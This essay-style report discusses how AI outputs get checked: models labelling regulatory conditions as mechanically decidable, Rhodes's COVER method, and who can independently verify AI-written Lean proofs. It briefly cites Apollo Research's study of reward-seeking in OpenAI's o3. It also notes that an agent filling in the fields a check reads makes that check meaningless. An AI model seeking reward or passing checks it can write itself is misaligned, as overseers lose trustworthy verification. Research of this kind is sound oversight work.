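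From version 2 to version 9, the gain was within the margins of error. By version 13, the training set had grown from 5,000 examples to 60,000, and the model had clearly improved again.

Performance did not collapse over these twelve rounds, unlike in many experiments with internal rewards. But the researchers also used a gentler training method, fine-tuning on successful attempts mixed with some unrelated text, which they found more stable than the reinforcement-learning methods they tried. All three lines of models used freed space as the signal, so comparing them can't separate the signal's effect from the training method's.

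### Who decides what a program can check

Someone has to decide which requirements a mechanical check can settle before using it. Suppose a rule requires a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. If a program makes that decision too, it may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, though no one has assessed whether the disclosure is adequate.

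Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can make this division. Rhodes split rules into 832 conditions, including some from the EU's AI Act, guidance from FINRA (a US financial regulator) and the rules for a working credit agent. Four models classified each condition as either "decidable", meaning that a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts, or a matter of judgment. The models produced about 22,000 labels across several wordings of the instructions.

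The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.92 and 0.99 out of 1. On 231 conditions from regulations, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled only 41 of these decidable, while Meta's Llama-3.1-70B labeled 145 decidable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. This overlap suggests that the two models ranked the conditions similarly but applied different thresholds for decidability.

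This is not easy to correct, because neither model was always stricter. On the regulations, GPT-4o wrongly called 1% of the judgment conditions decidable, and Llama 37%. On the credit agent's 73 rules, GPT-4o's rate was 71% and Llama's was 46%. A newer reasoning model made the same mistake on 92% of the judgment conditions in those rules. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they refer to data fields with names such as "customer_consent_logged".

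When all four models called a condition in the regulations decidable, they were right 97% of the time. On the agent's rules, they were right only 83% of the time. Rhodes's percentages imply that all four wrongly called about seven of the 24 judgment conditions there decidable. If their errors had been independent, they would have all made this mistake on only one or two. Requiring unanimity therefore gave the least protection on the agent's rules, where a system would act on the label without asking anyone.

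More detailed instructions raised kappa on the regulations to between 0.55 and 0.69, but the models were agreeing more often on wrong labels. Rhodes reports an accuracy of 57.7% with a decision procedure and worked examples, compared with 88.8% without them.

Rhodes's method, COVER, starts with the conditions that all the models classify as decidable, writes a program for each and tests it. The program must read only data that the agent cannot write, and its result must change when the relevant data changes but not when a record is reworded by fixed rules. The first requirement applies the second condition of independence. If the agent fills in "customer_consent_logged", a program that reads the field shows only that the agent made the entry.

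An earlier version of the method compared each program's results with a judge model's verdicts. Agreement with the judge rose from 30% to 77% across groups of conditions, while the share of conditions that were truly decidable did not change. A judge and a program can agree on every case because both reduce "adequate disclosure" to the same superficial test. COVER avoids this problem by running the program on altered data, but it rejects some conditions that a program could have settled, and those go back to a judge.

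A language model assigned the true labels on the real rules, which is a serious limitation in a study of whether models can assign such labels. Rhodes also had a person classify 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers, and the models still disagreed considerably, with kappas between 0.34 and 0.48. The disagreement is therefore better established than the exact error rates. The agent's rules also contain few judgment conditions in the sample, so GPT-4o's 71% represents only 17 conditions.

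### Who runs the check

An outside evaluator can add independence only if the developer provides enough access. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines exhausted his computer's memory. He told the company he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary use of a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He therefore depended on Anthropic for the hardware he needed to evaluate its proof.

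Dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann proof themselves, so its acceptance did not depend on any one evaluator's resources or goodwill. Such independent checking may become harder as proofs grow. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and says that the current method of running external checkers does not scale to that size.

OpenAI initially withheld its 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Outsiders could not check the result in the meantime. The committee later published the Lean code with its assessment but kept the long explanation private. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations from the code.

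Woit accuses the committee of supporting a misleading announcement by a company trying to justify a valuation of more than a trillion dollars, and he wants the committee to publish everything and disband. His accusation is about the committee's judgment of what the result means. The members' ties to OpenAI matter little to whether the Lean code is valid, because anyone can now run the code through a checker that neither the company nor the committee wrote.

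The same reasoning explains why OpenAI could help find bugs in Lean's kernel without compromising it, although the company has an interest in getting its own proofs accepted. Each bug came with something others could test, and Lean's developers fixed it in public. An evaluator's connections matter more when outsiders cannot repeat the work. Apollo Research's study of reward-seeking, a collaboration with OpenAI, used versions of o3 saved during training that were available only through OpenAI, so other researchers cannot repeat it without the company's permission. An evaluator that needs such permission for its next study could lose access by publishing an unwelcome result, even if this risk never affects what it reports.
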